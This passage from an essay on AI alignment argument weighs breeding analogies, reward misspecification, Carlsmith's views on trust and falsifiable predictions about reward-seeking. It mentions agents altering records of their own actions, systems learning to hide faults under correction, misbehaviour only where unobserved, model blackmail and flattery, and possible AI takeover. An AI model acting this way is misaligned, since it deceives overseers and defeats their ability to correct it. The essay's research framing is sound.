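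The animal experiments fit both sides. Muir was a breeder, and he got hens that lived longer and laid more. He measured most of what he wanted, in the kind of cage where the hens would live. Wade was in effect a breeder too, since he chose the selection criterion, and he got several outcomes he had not asked for. He never changed his rule after seeing the results. If he had wanted beetles that simply laid fewer eggs, he could have thrown out the vials of cannibals and slow growers and kept breeding from the rest.

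Ofria revised his rule, and his third attempt to stop digital organisms from replicating faster succeeded. He could measure how fast they replicated, and he lost only time when an attempt failed. Correction works well under those conditions, and a developer who works under them can recover from some bad forecasts.

*What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a case in which they may not hold, the "distributional leap" from situations where an AI could not take over the world to situations where it could. Developers can't safely test a model in the second kind of situation, because a failure there might leave nobody able to correct it.

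Correction can also teach a system to hide its faults. In Astral Codex Ten's satirical story *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, a man who favours solving problems as they arise is held captive in hell. When he points out a flaw in his captors' plan for controlling him, one of them thanks him, beats him for thinking that way and declares the problem solved. The story is not evidence, but Cotra found that agents had put great effort into altering the records of their actions.

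Rewriting the reward also has limits. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, note that people often reward both their goal and what they believe will lead to it. The designers of the bicycle program did this when they rewarded it for riding towards its destination. A second reward function based on the same mistaken belief may repeat the error.

### What trust would have to rest on

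In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith distinguishes refusing to count a wish as evidence from having little trust in particular things, such as nature, institutions or intelligence. He thinks Yudkowsky conflates the two. Carlsmith uses the group selectionists as an example of wishful thinking, though he also noticed that Wade's paper does not support Yudkowsky's account of the beetles.

The first attitude amounts to the narrow lesson and doesn't imply the second attitude. Someone who refuses to treat comfort as a reason for belief can still trust a parent or a natural process, given evidence that it deserves trust. Carlsmith therefore thinks how much to trust something is mainly an empirical question.

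He also reconstructs an argument for starting out distrustful. Shaking a box of sand will almost never produce a sandcastle. If a good future is a similarly particular arrangement, an arbitrary process probably won't produce one. It probably won't produce a particular kind of evil either, so the natural expectation is indifference, which can still be disastrous if a powerful AI would use the sand for something else. The argument also depends on what one values, since a person who wanted only the absence of sandcastles could be optimistic.

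Carlsmith stresses that evidence can quickly overturn such starting assumptions. For example, people have no trouble finding their cars, even though most arrangements of atoms are not cars. Training also differs from shaking a box, because developers reward millions of answers for being roughly what they want. The sandcastle example is a reason to ask for evidence before trusting a trained system, but it can't be used to estimate how often training fails.

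Pessimism can also come from something other than evidence. *Notes on deep atheism* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how personal tragedies and encounters with nature's brutality can change a person's attitude towards the universe, often in their instincts more than their beliefs. A forecast based on such an instinct lacks evidence, just as one based on hope does.

Evidence for trusting an optimizer would have to come from conditions like those in which people will rely on it. The good record of Newsham's pigs came from their own pens, so it was not evidence of that kind.

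### Observations that would count

The main complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be falsified. The complaint has force if friendly behaviour never counts against the theory and every failure counts for it. But each of the objections suggests observations that would favour one side.

| Objection | What it weakens | Would favour the objection | Would favour the comparison |
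|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent changes the policy directly | Forecasts about new situations | Trained behaviour holds up when conditions change greatly | One trained model changes as much as human diets did |
| Reward need not become the goal | The claim that RL must produce reward-seekers | Models finish tasks that earn them nothing | Models take the reward and leave the task undone |
| The search starts from human text | The use of beetles as a guide to language models | Forecasts from human behaviour stay accurate as RL increases | Such forecasts get worse as RL increases |
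| Developers can revise the reward | The claim that failures will be permanent | A repair also works where nobody is checking | Misbehaviour falls only where someone is checking |

Turner has turned the second row into a public prediction that a published result could prove wrong. The result would have to show a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that also tries to influence the reward signal itself. The preference for reward would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that taught it.

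A second prediction, about why reward-seeking might arise, would require it to appear even in a model trained on no text about AI, or other good evidence that the model was not just imitating its training text. If reward-seeking disappeared in such a model, human text would have been the source of the problem, and the argument from human data would no longer be purely reassuring.

Lists of bad behaviour can't settle the matter, because they grow even if misbehaviour becomes rarer. A fairer test would choose a set of unusual situations in advance, keep them out of training, and track how often each new generation of models misbehaves in them. The theory of strange drives would be hard to reconcile with a steady fall in that rate as reinforcement learning increased, as would the forum post's optimism with a steady rise.

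Yudkowsky and Soares warn that lessons from today's language models may not carry over to a superintelligence, which might come from new methods or redesign itself. If they are right, a fall in misbehaviour would not be very reassuring, but the blackmail and the flattery would also be weak evidence about a superintelligence.
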